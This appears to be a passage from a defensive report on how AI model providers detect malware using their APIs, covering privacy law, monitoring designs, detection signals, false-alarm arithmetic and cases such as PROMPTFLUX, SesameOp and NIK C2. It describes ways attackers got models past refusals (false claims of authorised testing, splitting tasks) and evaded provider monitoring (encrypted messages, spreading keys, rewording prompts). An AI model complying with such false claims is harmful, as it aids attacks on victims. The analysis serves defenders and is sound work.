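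Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies in August, but within weeks they were building similar compromises. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, automatically looks for patterns across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity.

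Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, and send any alert to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the text. Anthropic planned a phased release from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it has let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

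Both designs work well when a key has been stolen, because the customer wants to know about the theft and stop it, and can check its own records. An alert is much less useful if it goes to a careless reseller, and harmful if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI can still act on the type and severity of an alert, but it needs the customer's cooperation to read the prompt that triggered it.

Confidential computing could let outsiders check such promises. It runs software inside a protected part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot see into, and remote attestation proves which software is running there. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that these methods can support strong safety checks without giving staff routine access to the protected text. Appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult. For example, an investigator who suspects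 a false alarm cannot simply open the protected text.

### What European law allows

A provider subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, needs a legal basis for processing personal data in its logs, including data about a victim who has never heard of the provider. The most suitable basis is Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing necessary for a legitimate interest of the provider or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned outweigh that interest.

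Recital 49, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, recognizes processing personal data for network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. One example it gives is preventing the spread of malicious code. The recital mentions emergency response teams, communications providers and security companies, and a model provider might not be any of these. But Article 6(1)(f), the legitimate-interest provision itself, has no such list and also covers third parties' interests, so a provider can rely on it to protect other people's computers as well as its own.

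Necessity is harder to show, because a provider that could find the same malware from timing and account records would struggle to justify having staff read everybody's prompts. Providers must also limit what they collect and delete what they no longer need. The victim's interests conflict, since few people want a stranger to read their passwords but most would want the provider to interrupt the theft.

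Stolen files may also include medical records or reveal someone's religion. Article 9 bans processing such data unless a specific exception applies, and general security monitoring is not one of the exceptions. A provider cannot know whether a prompt contains such data until its software has examined it, so the provider is in a stronger legal position if it masks or discards personal details early.

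Under its contract with the provider, a business customer normally decides what happens to its data, and the provider processes that data on the customer's instructions. But when the provider inspects prompts to enforce its own rules, it is probably acting for its own purposes and so needs its own justification.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive has stricter rules on confidentiality. It prohibits anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications that pass through public communications services without the users' consent or specific legal authority. These services connect people with one another, as phone networks and messaging apps do. The rule probably does not cover an ordinary model API, because a program that sends text to a model is not exchanging messages with a person. It could apply to a messaging company that builds a model into its chats.

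### Whether American privacy law covers a model API

The main American law here, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, does little to stop a provider from reading its own logs, because its ban on unauthorised access exempts conduct the provider authorises. It mainly limits whom the provider may show them to. Section 2702 prohibits two kinds of service offered to the public, electronic communication services and remote computing services, from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include disclosures made with consent, to protect the provider's rights or property, and in some emergencies.

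In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) concludes that the Act covers AI companies and that both prompts and replies count as contents. Courts have long treated text typed into search engines and web forms as contents, even though a computer receives it. She also draws on *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, in which Pell and Salgado (2026) favour a single warrant rule for user content and argue that a prompt can be a communication even if no second person is involved.

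The Act's wording supports this view. It defines a remote computing service as one that offers the public "computer storage or processing services", which fairly describes a model API. Federal investigators also cited the Act when they sought a warrant for OpenAI's records, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have just reused a template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel discussion in which lawyers agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

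A California appeals court read the Act more narrowly in July 2024, in a murder case involving Snap and Meta. According to the opinion on the California Courts website, the Act did not cover the two companies because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. EFF asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision, arguing that people keep their right to privacy even when a provider can access their messages.

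If other courts followed the appeals court's reasoning, whether the Act covers a provider would depend partly on how it uses prompts. A company that trains its models on them would look much like Snap. One that reads them only to catch abuse would have a better claim to be covered. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer agrees. A provider that lost coverage could more easily give LAMEHUG's prompts to CERT-UA, but its honest customers would lose a protection they may rely on. Federal courts do not have to follow a California court's reading of a federal law, so for now a cautious provider should assume that the Act applies.

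Stolen keys complicate this further. The Act defines a user as someone the provider has "duly authorized", which probably doesn't include a thief. If a model API is a remote computing service, the subscriber can consent to disclosure, so the rightful owner of a stolen key could probably let the provider share what the thief sent. The position of the person whose files are in the prompt is less clear, because the request came from their computer but they neither wrote it nor knew about it.

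### Four ways to inspect traffic

The least intrusive option is to keep only metadata, such as the account, time, internet address, volume and cost of each request. A provider can do this even under zero retention, which applies to prompts and replies. Metadata exposes little about the victim, apart from an address when the request comes straight from the infected machine. It can reveal unusual activity but not the content of a request. LAMEHUG made only two requests per machine, so its metadata could look like that of a small company's inventory script.

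Automated classifiers scan the text without showing it to a person, and they can run while the model answers and keep only a score. The classifiers that OpenAI has used with zero retention assess each request separately, so they would probably miss HONESTCUE's innocent-looking request for code. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a similar problem, in which several prompts each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. A correct flag also has a downside for the victim. If a classifier at Anthropic flagged a prompt full of stolen passwords, the company could keep those passwords for two years instead of 30 days.

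A third method looks for patterns across many conversations while hiding individual ones from analysts. Anthropic introduced one such tool, Clio, in December 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Before analysts see the results, Clio drops groups with too few people or conversations and checks again for private information. Clio uncovered a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, although the individual conversations did not look like violations.

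That is close to what a provider needs when the same implant runs on hundreds of machines. But the minimum group size that protects ordinary users also hides an attacker who uses one account to infect five chosen ministries. Urania, a method that Google researchers published in 2025, mathematically guarantees that no single conversation can change the results by more than a set amount. This improves privacy but makes rare events even harder to see. No such tool can analyse text that the provider didn't keep.

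Google uses a related technique for a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. It logs prompts and replies inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days and turns them into what it calls "anonymized shingles". In text analysis, a shingle is usually a short run of consecutive words, and documents that share many shingles are near copies. Comparing shingles should work well against malware that repeats a fixed prompt, even if the victim's details change each time. An attacker could defeat this comparison by having a model reword the prompt for every request.

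Human review is the most intrusive method, and it is easiest to defend when a provider uses it only after the evidence passes a set threshold. A person can check a strange prompt against the account's history and may recognise a legitimate administrator whose activity was misclassified. But people are slow, and they see only what an earlier stage has flagged. Anthropic restricts review of the logs for its strongest models to a small approved group and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. This discourages misuse by staff, although a reviewer still sees the victim's data.

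Masking personal data could reduce that exposure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes a freely available model that finds and removes details such as names and bank account numbers. Malware often sends the same instructions from every machine and changes only the victim's data, so a reviewer could often judge a prompt without seeing that data. But the hidden details may be the only clue to who the victim is. A provider that intends to warn victims would need to keep the original prompt encrypted and let a second employee unlock it only for that purpose.

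## Detecting malware among ordinary API traffic

Even a provider with complete logs has to find a handful of malware requests among millions of ordinary ones. It can look for content signals, which are signs of misuse in the text of prompts or replies, such as a request for commands that collect someone's documents. It can also look for account-level signals, which are patterns in how an account or key is used, such as when it sends requests and from how many internet addresses. Ordinary software produces most of the same signals, so a provider usually needs several before drawing a conclusion.

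### Signals in the text

An implant with a prompt written into its code sends the same words from every machine, whereas people rarely phrase a long question identically. A provider can look for this repetition without storing any text. It converts each prompt into a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same words, then counts how many accounts and addresses send each fingerprint. This should work on LAMEHUG's fixed prompts. It would fail if malware added the victim's details to the prompt, because changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint.

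Repeated prompts aren't suspicious by themselves. A recipe app sends the same instructions from every customer's phone, and a popular coding tool may send the same opening paragraph millions of times a day.

Another content signal is a prompt that demands output with no surrounding text. LAMEHUG and PROMPTFLUX both included prompts asking for only commands or code, because an opening sentence could cause an error when the malware ran the reply. Any developer whose program reads a model's answers has to ask for something similar, so the output's effect matters more than its format. A request for only the commands to copy every document on a computer deserves more attention than a request for only a list of ingredients.

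### Signals in the account

An API key used from many unrelated IP addresses may mean that malware is carrying it from machine to machine, or that a developer has left it inside a phone app. Fishbein traced the large share of Gemini keys in her VirusTotal search to Android developers. If a provider looks only at addresses, a badly built app with 10,000 users looks much like an implant on 10,000 machines. The provider has a reason to contact the account holder in both cases, since anyone can copy the key from the app.

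Regular timing suggests that a program is sending the requests, but most API customers use programs, and many of those run on a schedule. Regular timing therefore helps identify malware mainly when it is new for that account or when many addresses follow the same schedule.

A sudden change in an account's request volume, or in the country its requests come from, is good evidence that somebody has stolen its key, because the provider can compare the account with its own past. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thieves who ran models on victims' accounts and left them with cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. A jump that large is hard to miss, but an implant that needs two replies per machine would barely change a busy customer's bill.

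Providers can also look for linked registrations, such as accounts opened within minutes of one another using the same payment card or device. If those accounts all then send the same unusual prompt, the evidence of malware is much stronger. This method works against an attacker who registers accounts in bulk, but not against one who collects API keys from unrelated people.

A provider then has to decide which suspicious accounts to examine first. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of investigations at Anthropic and questions whether an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques is a good measure of risk. The most dangerous attackers stood out by letting the model run the attack by itself, including deciding what to do next. Anthropic sorted all 13,873 of its observations into MITRE ATT&CK categories, but found that the catalogue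 had no entries for this autonomous behaviour.

A provider might detect some malware from the timing of its requests. If a new request follows each reply within a second, all night, probably nobody is reading the replies. Legitimate AI agents behave the same way, so timing would help to rank accounts already suspected on other evidence.

### PROMPTFLUX

PROMPTFLUX gives a provider more signs to detect than most of the known families do. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified it in early June 2025. It is a Windows script that opens a decoy installer to distract the user and contacts Gemini with an API key written into its code. A module named "Thinking Robot" periodically asks Gemini for new code that would help the script evade antivirus software, and to return only that code. The malware saves Gemini's answers in a log file.

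The malware was unfinished. In the samples with this module, the function for replacing the script with Gemini's new code was switched off, and another feature limited the number of API calls. A different version prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour. Each new copy had to keep the decoy, the key and the instructions for further rewriting, so that it could produce the next one.

The text of these requests is a strong signal because they openly ask for help evading antivirus software. The version that rewrites itself adds an unusual clue, since Gemini's reply was supposed to contain the API key that the malware used to send the request. Software could check for that key in the reply while the model is answering and store nothing afterwards. Some honest developers would trigger the check by asking a coding assistant to repair a file that contains their key, but they would benefit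 from a warning too.

The account-level signals depend on how far PROMPTFLUX spread. One infected computer asking for a rewrite every hour makes 24 requests a day, which looks like traffic from any scheduled script. If 200 computers shared the API key, Google would receive 4,800 requests a day from up to 200 addresses, all with similar instructions. The malware tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, so an outbreak could have produced that pattern. During testing, it may have run on only one or two machines, and then the text of the requests would have been Google's best chance of noticing it.

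Google's description of PROMPTFLUX relies on samples of the malware, so it doesn't establish whether Google could have caught it by monitoring Gemini's traffic alone. Once its analysts had the samples, Google could act without persuading another company. It disabled the assets behind the activity and used what it had learned to improve its classifiers and train Gemini to refuse such requests.

That refusal training could work particularly well against an implant with a fixed prompt, because the implant can't rephrase a request that the model refuses. PROMPTFLUX called the latest version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which kept it working when Google replaced an older version but would also have exposed it to any new refusals in the replacement.

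### How much refusals help

A person can argue with a model and often persuade it. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) examines prompt logs that coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, left on attackers' computers. The researchers, from Cisco's security research group Talos, collected what they call a "significant corpus" of these files and presented it as a series of cases, ranging from fraud to the search for software flaws.

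In the cases studied, refusals gave little protection. Most attackers got what they wanted without any clever technique, usually by telling the model that they had permission. Some models asked for proof, but one attacker who met resistance switched to a model without such restrictions. Other attackers split an operation into small tasks that each looked innocent, which worked because the safeguards checked each request separately.

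The sample probably leaves out careful attackers, since the researchers got the files because attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs also record people working with coding assistants, not malware calling an API, so they can't establish how often a model would refuse a request from malware.

A malware author can try different wordings by hand until the model complies, then write the successful version into the malware. A provider should therefore expect the malware's prompt to have already got past its model's refusals. This testing may leave evidence, such as a run of refusals on one account followed by the wording that later arrives from many machines. If the provider has kept the earlier text, it might be able to trace the prompt back to the malware author.

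Biasini's team also had trouble telling criminals from legitimate security testers, even with long records of their requests. In several cases the researchers could not determine whether someone was working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model. Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for security flaws for a living. Since specialists with the whole conversation can't always tell the two groups apart, a classifier can't be expected to do so from one prompt.

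### SesameOp

Microsoft found that the SesameOp backdoor used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom chatbots, as a place to leave messages, so the models had nothing to refuse.

The malware carried an OpenAI key. When it started, it looked in the attacker's account for a vector store (a collection of files that an assistant can search) named after the infected computer, and created one if there was none. It then read the account's list of assistants. An ordinary assistant's description might say that it answers questions about holiday bookings. Here the description was one of three words. One meant that the malware should wait, another that an order was ready, and the third that a result was ready for the attacker.

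The implant collected an order by downloading a message, then deleted both the message and the assistant that pointed to it. It decrypted the order and ran it on the victim's computer. It then compressed and encrypted the result, posted it as a new message, and created another assistant that pointed the attacker to it.

Content signals were nearly useless in this case because OpenAI had the messages but not the key to decrypt them. A classifier would have found only apparently random characters. Account-level signals were more promising. The account created assistants that never answered a question, gave them computer names written in a simple encoding, and repeatedly deleted them. OpenAI could have counted these events without reading any messages.

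The signs of SesameOp are easier to see now than they were at the time. A rule that flagged every unused assistant would mostly have found abandoned projects, and some developers store odd-looking data for good reasons. The combination of clues is more distinctive, but nobody would have thought to look for it without already knowing about SesameOp.

Microsoft's incident response team discovered the backdoor in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at the victim's organisation, where the attackers had been present for several months. The investigators found web shells, small programs that let an attacker run commands on a server. These received commands from processes that used tampered copies of Microsoft's Visual Studio programming tools. The team found the backdoor by searching for other Visual Studio tools that were loading unusual files.

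OpenAI had none of that evidence, only a valid key and some stored objects. Microsoft later published a search that lets network defenders list the programs on their computers that contact OpenAI's API and the number of days each one did so. A programming tool with no AI features would look strange in that list, even though its requests could look acceptable to OpenAI.

Microsoft gave its findings to OpenAI, and the two companies jointly examined the attacker's use of the service. OpenAI disabled a key and an account that the attacker had probably used. The companies confirmed that the account had made only limited API calls and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models or services.

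No model provider can detect malware whose traffic never reaches it. The strain that Akamai examined sends its messages to a web address that imitates the usual format of a model API but belongs to the attacker's own program on Tencent's cloud service. Akamai compared the strain's requests with traffic at 151 of its customers' endpoints, all of which broadly followed the standard format. The difference is detectable on the victim's network.

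### Where the signals fail

The table compares the signals with what researchers have published about each family. Its entries are inferences from how the malware works, not results from tests on a provider's traffic.

| Family | Text of the requests | Addresses using each key | Timing and volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Strong: asks for code to evade antivirus software | Useful if one copy spreads widely | Hourly in one version, but low volume |
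| SesameOp | Fails: messages are encrypted | Weak if the attacker has few victims | Odd pattern of creating and deleting assistants |
| LAMEHUG | Strong if the provider compares accounts | Weak: about 270 tokens spread the traffic | Weak: about two requests per machine |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Strong: offers the model a menu of attacks | Depends on whether copies share keys | Each provider sees only its own share |
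| HONESTCUE | Weak: the request for code looks innocent | Unknown | Unknown |
| NIK C2, using a victim's key | Can be strong: stolen passwords in the prompt | Fails: the victim's own address looks normal | Weak unless use rises sharply |
| QUIETVAULT | Possible: asks an AI tool to search for secrets | Fails: the victim's own tool sends the request | Weak: looks like a developer at work |

LAMEHUG shows why a provider shouldn't examine each API token in isolation. If the malware had infected 540 computers and divided them evenly among 270 tokens, each token would have served two computers and sent about four requests in total. No sensible limit on requests or IP addresses per token would have caught that, but a provider that compared prompts across accounts would have seen the same wording under all 270 tokens.

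CLOSEDQUORUM splits its traffic among companies because it chooses each step by a vote of up to four models. Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, says the models choose from a fixed menu, including stealing data, injecting code and making the malware survive a restart. In a tie, DeepSeek's choice has the highest priority and Gemini's the lowest. Google could see the question and Gemini's vote, but not the other votes. It could not tell from that request alone which action the malware took.

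Splitting the traffic among four companies doesn't conceal its purpose, because the menu would look suspicious to all of them. But each company sees less of the traffic, and the implant might keep working if only one of them closes an account.

When malware uses a victim's own API key, as NIK C2 can, most account-level signals disappear because the requests come from the usual computer, under the usual key, and perhaps during working hours. The provider must then rely on the text itself, which it may have agreed not to keep.

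### Why accurate checks still produce false alarms

Suppose malware is using 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 active keys. The provider's check catches 95% of the malicious keys and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. These figures are invented, and they favor the provider.

The check catches 95 malicious keys. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 innocent keys, or about 1,000. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 alerts are therefore correct, which gives the check a precision, as statisticians call this share, of about 9%. Precision is low because innocent keys outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alerts.

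A provider that cut off every flagged key would therefore harm more than ten innocent customers for each attacker it stopped. Investigating every flagged key, at 15 minutes each, would take one analyst almost seven working weeks.

Now suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged keys, and it keeps 90% of the true alerts but only 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Malicious keys | Innocent keys | Precision |
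|---|---|---|---|
| All keys | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first check | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| After a second, independent check | About 86 | About 10 | 90% |
| After a second check that keeps half the false alerts | About 86 | About 500 | 15% |

An independent second check leaves about 96 alerts, of which nine in ten are correct. One analyst could review them in three working days. However, the provider misses about 14 malicious keys using both checks, up from five using the first alone.

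The improvement from combining a content check with an account check depends on the two making different mistakes. An IT company might run the same inventory script at hundreds of its clients' offices. The content check would flag the script for requesting Windows commands, and the account check would flag it for using one key at hundreds of unrelated addresses. Both flags would result from the same innocent business, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence of malware.

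If many false alerts are of this kind, the second check won't remove 99% of them. If it removes only half, precision falls to 15% (last row of the table). In the worst case, it removes no false alerts and loses some true ones, which leaves the provider slightly worse off than without it. Two checks can also miss the same attackers. A malware author who spreads requests over hundreds of API keys to avoid one volume limit will probably avoid another.

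Providers can find out how independent their checks are by investigating a random sample of alerts and recording why each false one occurred. They should also account for how often they test each key. The example tests each key once. If a provider instead tested every request with the same 0.1% error rate, and the errors were independent, an innocent key that sent 1,000 requests in a day would have a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

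The share of alerts that are false also depends on how rare the malware is. If ten of the million keys were malicious instead of 100, the same two independent checks would leave about nine true alerts and ten false ones, so more than half would be false.

The true number is unknown, but some evidence suggests it is small. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples that involve AI in some way, including some that merely imitate an AI company's brand. Only 12 had turned up on computers running security software from Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. Most of the rest were prototypes, security tests or researchers' submissions. A provider can't use these figures directly in the calculation, because they count files seen by one security company, not keys at a model provider, but they suggest that it should plan on cases being rare.

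An alert with 9% precision can justify a closer look at the account's behaviour, but hardly an immediate ban. At 90% precision, it could justify a temporary restriction, as long as the one in ten restricted customers who were wrongly flagged can get help quickly.

### Searching malware for keys and prompts

Outside researchers can supply evidence that a provider's checks can't, because the researchers examine the malware rather than the API traffic. Malware that uses a commercial model usually has to carry a prompt and an API key, or some way of getting them, and researchers can search files for prompts and keys.

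In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe two such searches by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. The first was for API keys, which have recognisable formats. Keys from Anthropic and Hugging Face, for instance, begin with known characters, and OpenAI's contain an encoded identifier. The researchers turned these formats into search rules, applied them to a year of files on VirusTotal, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

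Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most of those files were harmless leaks and only some were linked to real malware. An embedded key therefore doesn't prove that a file is malicious, and researchers face the same problem with false alarms as providers do. Fishbein's similar search found only about a tenth as many keys, which suggests that the totals depend heavily on how each team searched.

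The second search looked for text that resembled a prompt, and the researchers then had a small language model judge whether each prompt was malicious. This worked better for finding unfamiliar malware, and it uncovered MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known program of its kind. Combining the two searches resembles the two-stage check in the example above, because the key shows that a file can probably reach a model and the prompt suggests what the file would use the model for.

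*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a free Cisco Talos toolkit that makes this kind of hunting easier for others to repeat. CAIRN searches information about files without downloading or running them. The information includes extracted text, antivirus labels, and records of what a file did in a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing suspicious programs. CAIRN has up to 24 filters, including ones that look for model providers' web addresses, scripts that use common AI libraries, and signs that a program runs a model locally.

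CAIRN then sorts the files into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** files contain some trace of AI, such as the address of OpenAI's API. This includes a great deal of ordinary software.
- **Tier 2** files combine several traces in a way that suggests the program really uses AI for an attack.
- **Tier 3** files match the confirmed characteristics of a named malware family.

The toolkit also maps links between files, such as a shared uploader or a web address that appears inside them. A researcher can start with one suspicious file and look for others linked to it. Talos has used CAIRN on malware going back to July 2025, according to Markovic, and found CLOSEDQUORUM with it.

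Files by different authors can contain similar text. Markovic reports that Talos traced one trick, text meant to stop an AI scanner from analysing a file, to a named instructor who teaches red-teaming (simulating attacks). Within a year of its first confirmed malicious use, the trick had appeared in unrelated malware. A provider that closed every account associated with a copied phrase could easily close the accounts of the instructor's students.

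These searches can miss malware. Researchers can't find a file that nobody has uploaded, and malware that uses its victim's key doesn't need to carry its own. Encoding can also hide a prompt. Splunk found that one LAMEHUG variant stored its prompt in Base64, a common way of turning data into a string of letters and numbers, so a search for ordinary English would miss it. But malware will usually decode the prompt before sending it to the model, which lets the provider read it.

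### How a finding reaches the provider

A discovery by outsiders helps only if the provider receives information it can act on. Google itself could act on PROMPTFLUX, and Microsoft reported SesameOp directly to OpenAI. Every provider could read CERT-UA's public alert about LAMEHUG, but the alert alone did not identify an account.

A report that contains a key lets the provider find one account immediately. The prompt may be more useful, because the provider can use it to search for accounts that the researcher doesn't know about. The public copy of CLOSEDQUORUM, for example, contained only placeholder keys, so it gave the four model companies no account to close. Fetterman also found development versions in which the malware's author inserted keys while building each copy. Different copies could carry different keys, but if they kept the same menu of attacks, a provider could still search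 for the menu's wording.

A provider may mistake a researcher who checks whether a key works for the attacker. Fishbein tested keys by asking each provider for a list of available models or for the key's identity. Although these requests contain no prompt, each successful one would appear in the account's history as a request from an unfamiliar address. A researcher should therefore tell the provider when the test took place and which address it came from.

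## Establishing who is using the account

After a provider flags an account for possible malware, it has to work out who is using the account. The attacker may have opened it, or a thief may be using an innocent customer's key. Malware may be using a key it found on an infected computer, so that the victim is billed for its requests. The user may also be a security tester or researcher, whose work resembles an attack because it imitates one.

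Each answer calls for a different response, since closing an account is safe only when the attacker opened it.

### What separates the four answers

The table lists the evidence for each answer and the consequences of a mistake. Its entries are inferences from how the documented cases worked.

| Who is using the account | Evidence for it | What can look the same | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
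| The attacker, who opened it | Little or no ordinary use before the suspicious requests | A forgotten account whose key somebody stole | A provider that treats the attacker as a victim of theft gives a warning and perhaps a new key |
| A thief with a stolen key | The owner's normal requests continue while unfamiliar addresses send different ones | A new office, contractor or product | A provider that blames the owner cuts off an innocent business |
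| Malware on the key owner's computer | The usual key and address, but requests unlike the owner's | An employee trying something new | If the provider only replaces the key, the malware can pick up the new one |
| A tester or researcher | A client, employer or university confirms the work | An attacker who claims to have permission | Too much suspicion obstructs defenders, and too little leaves an attacker with a working model |

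An account's history is usually the best place to start. The SesameOp account that Microsoft investigated with OpenAI, for example, had little activity. A business whose key had been stolen would normally have used the account for its own work, so the attacker probably opened this one. But the key could also have been stolen from someone who opened the account and forgot about it.

A stolen key is easier to recognise if the owner is still using it, because the owner's usual requests keep arriving from the usual servers while different requests arrive from elsewhere. Thieves also test keys before they use or sell them. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) describes test requests that limit the model's reply to a single token (a word or part of one), which keeps the volume too low to trigger an alert. Developers check their own connections in similar ways, so one such request is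 weak evidence of theft. But an address that tests keys from 40 unrelated accounts almost certainly belongs to a thief or to a researcher like Fishbein.

More than one answer can be true at once. A thief can steal a penetration tester's key, and malware on one company's computer can use a key stolen from another company. In the second case, the provider would have two victims to deal with, but only the company whose key was stolen would be its customer.

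### NIK C2 and the victim's own key

NIK C2's operator types a prompt into a control panel and chooses an OpenAI model. The panel passes both to the implant on the infected computer, and the implant needs an API key to send the request. If the operator hasn't supplied one, the implant looks for an environment variable named OPENAI_API_KEY, according to Mascellino. Environment variables are named settings that programs can read, and developers often keep their keys in them. Talos, which discovered the malware, considers the fallback deliberate.

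According to Raghuprasad, the implant then sends the request itself, waits up to 60 seconds for the answer, and encrypts it before returning it to the operator.

Suppose the infected computer belongs to an accounting firm that uses OpenAI's models to sort invoices. OpenAI's records of the malware's requests would contain the firm's API key and internet address, the time, the model and the amount of text. OpenAI would add the cost to the firm's bill. If OpenAI had kept the text, an investigator might also find captured passwords, a question about them and the model's answer.

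As with other implants, the records would not show who the attacker was or which program sent the request. An investigator could see that the model had answered, but not that the answer was then sent in encrypted form from the firm's network to the operator's control panel.

According to Talos, this leaves nothing in OpenAI's billing or access logs that anyone could attribute to the attacker. The prompts may still offer clues. An accounting firm has little reason to ask a model about captured keystrokes, and an operator who reuses the same wording on several victims would link their accounts. But a search for one fixed prompt, which should work well against LAMEHUG, could easily miss NIK C2 because its operator can type anything.

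If the operator supplies a key, OpenAI would see that one key in use at every victim's address, a pattern that a provider can look for. The key might lead to an account that the operator opened, or to another victim of theft. If the operator switches to the keys on infected computers, the activity is spread across separate accounts, each of which appears to be in use at its owner's usual address.

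Restricting a key to approved internet addresses, as OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, protects against a thief who uses the key from another address. It would not stop NIK C2 on a computer whose address the customer had approved. Replacing the key might not help for long either, because the implant could read the new key if the accounting firm put it in the same environment variable. The firm has to clean the computer before it installs a new key.

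OpenAI therefore can't settle the question from its own records. It needs the firm to say whether an employee sent the prompts and to find out which program on the computer contacted the API. That search could also reveal the implant's connection to its control panel, which is the best lead to the operator.

How often the fallback works is unknown. Most home computers don't have an OpenAI key, so the fallback probably matters mainly on developers' machines and company servers.

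### The scale of stolen-key use

Using a stolen credential to run a model on someone else's account is also known as LLMjacking. The most detailed figures on it come from a study that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November 2026 with Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the figures draw on Mandiant's work for victims across several cloud and model companies. The victims were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, and worked in financial services, retail, technology and transport.

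In some incidents, thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and some organisations' charges reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that the charges can jump within hours. The cost of cryptojacking, where criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, usually builds up more slowly.

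Much of this access is for resale. Google calls services that pool stolen access and resell it "LLM Mixers". One of them, Jet Night, made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left a victim with nearly $1 million in costs. According to Duggan, it advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate equivalent.

Other security companies have seen similar volumes. Business Standard (2026) describes a CrowdStrike case from May in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The attacker had a long-term key to a company's cloud account but at first couldn't reach the AI models, so they obtained temporary credentials, gave themselves more permissions and completed the steps for model access. Unit 42 estimates that resale services can generate tens of millions of calls a day, which cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars.

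Google's figures are not averages. As Duggan points out, the study doesn't give the number of incidents or victims, or the total loss. Mandiant's clients are organisations that noticed something wrong and called for help, so the study probably misses less noticeable thefts.

The study also does not measure malware, since it names no malware family. There is less evidence connecting stolen keys with attacks on other people. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums.

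Resale makes identification harder because the person who sends a request may not be the thief. A student who bought a cheap subscription, a company avoiding regional restrictions and a malware operator could all be using one stolen key at the same time. Once the provider establishes that a key is stolen, it knows who should get the account back, but not who the attacker is.

Heavy use of a stolen API key can continue for weeks. In March, attackers stole a key for publicly available models from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which disclosed the theft in August (METR, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, they used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, which is nearly $29,000 a day.

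The model's developer had given METR the credits, so METR did not lose $600,000 of its own money, but it also had no rising bill to alert it. Its ordinary work may also have made the misuse somewhat harder to notice, because testing AI agents can take many requests, including some alarming ones. METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information.

A customer who can overlook use on that scale is unlikely to notice malware that makes a few requests a day with their key. Spending limits and billing alerts therefore help mainly against resellers.

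### Claims of authorised testing

Penetration testers attack a client's systems with the client's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their prompts can match an attacker's word for word. Testers differ from attackers in having an agreement with the client, which the model cannot check.

In July, *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a hacker who told Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its model, that he was an authorised penetration tester. Gemini accepted the claim. The same trick was common in the prompt logs that Cisco Talos examined.

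When a provider decides who is using an account, it should ignore any claim of permission made in a prompt. The same claim is more useful when the customer makes it to the provider's staff, because staff can check it. They can ask for the client's name, the dates of the security test and the systems it covers, then contact the client using contact details they have found themselves. If the account has been attacking systems the test doesn't cover, the claim fails even if the client is real.

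Testers can also establish who they are before anyone flags them. Anthropic has three levels of access in its Cyber Verification Program:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. It is open to security teams, people who maintain open-source software, bug bounty hunters (who report flaws for rewards) and individual researchers, among others.
- Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and the development of attack tools, and is for testing firms and companies' in-house teams.
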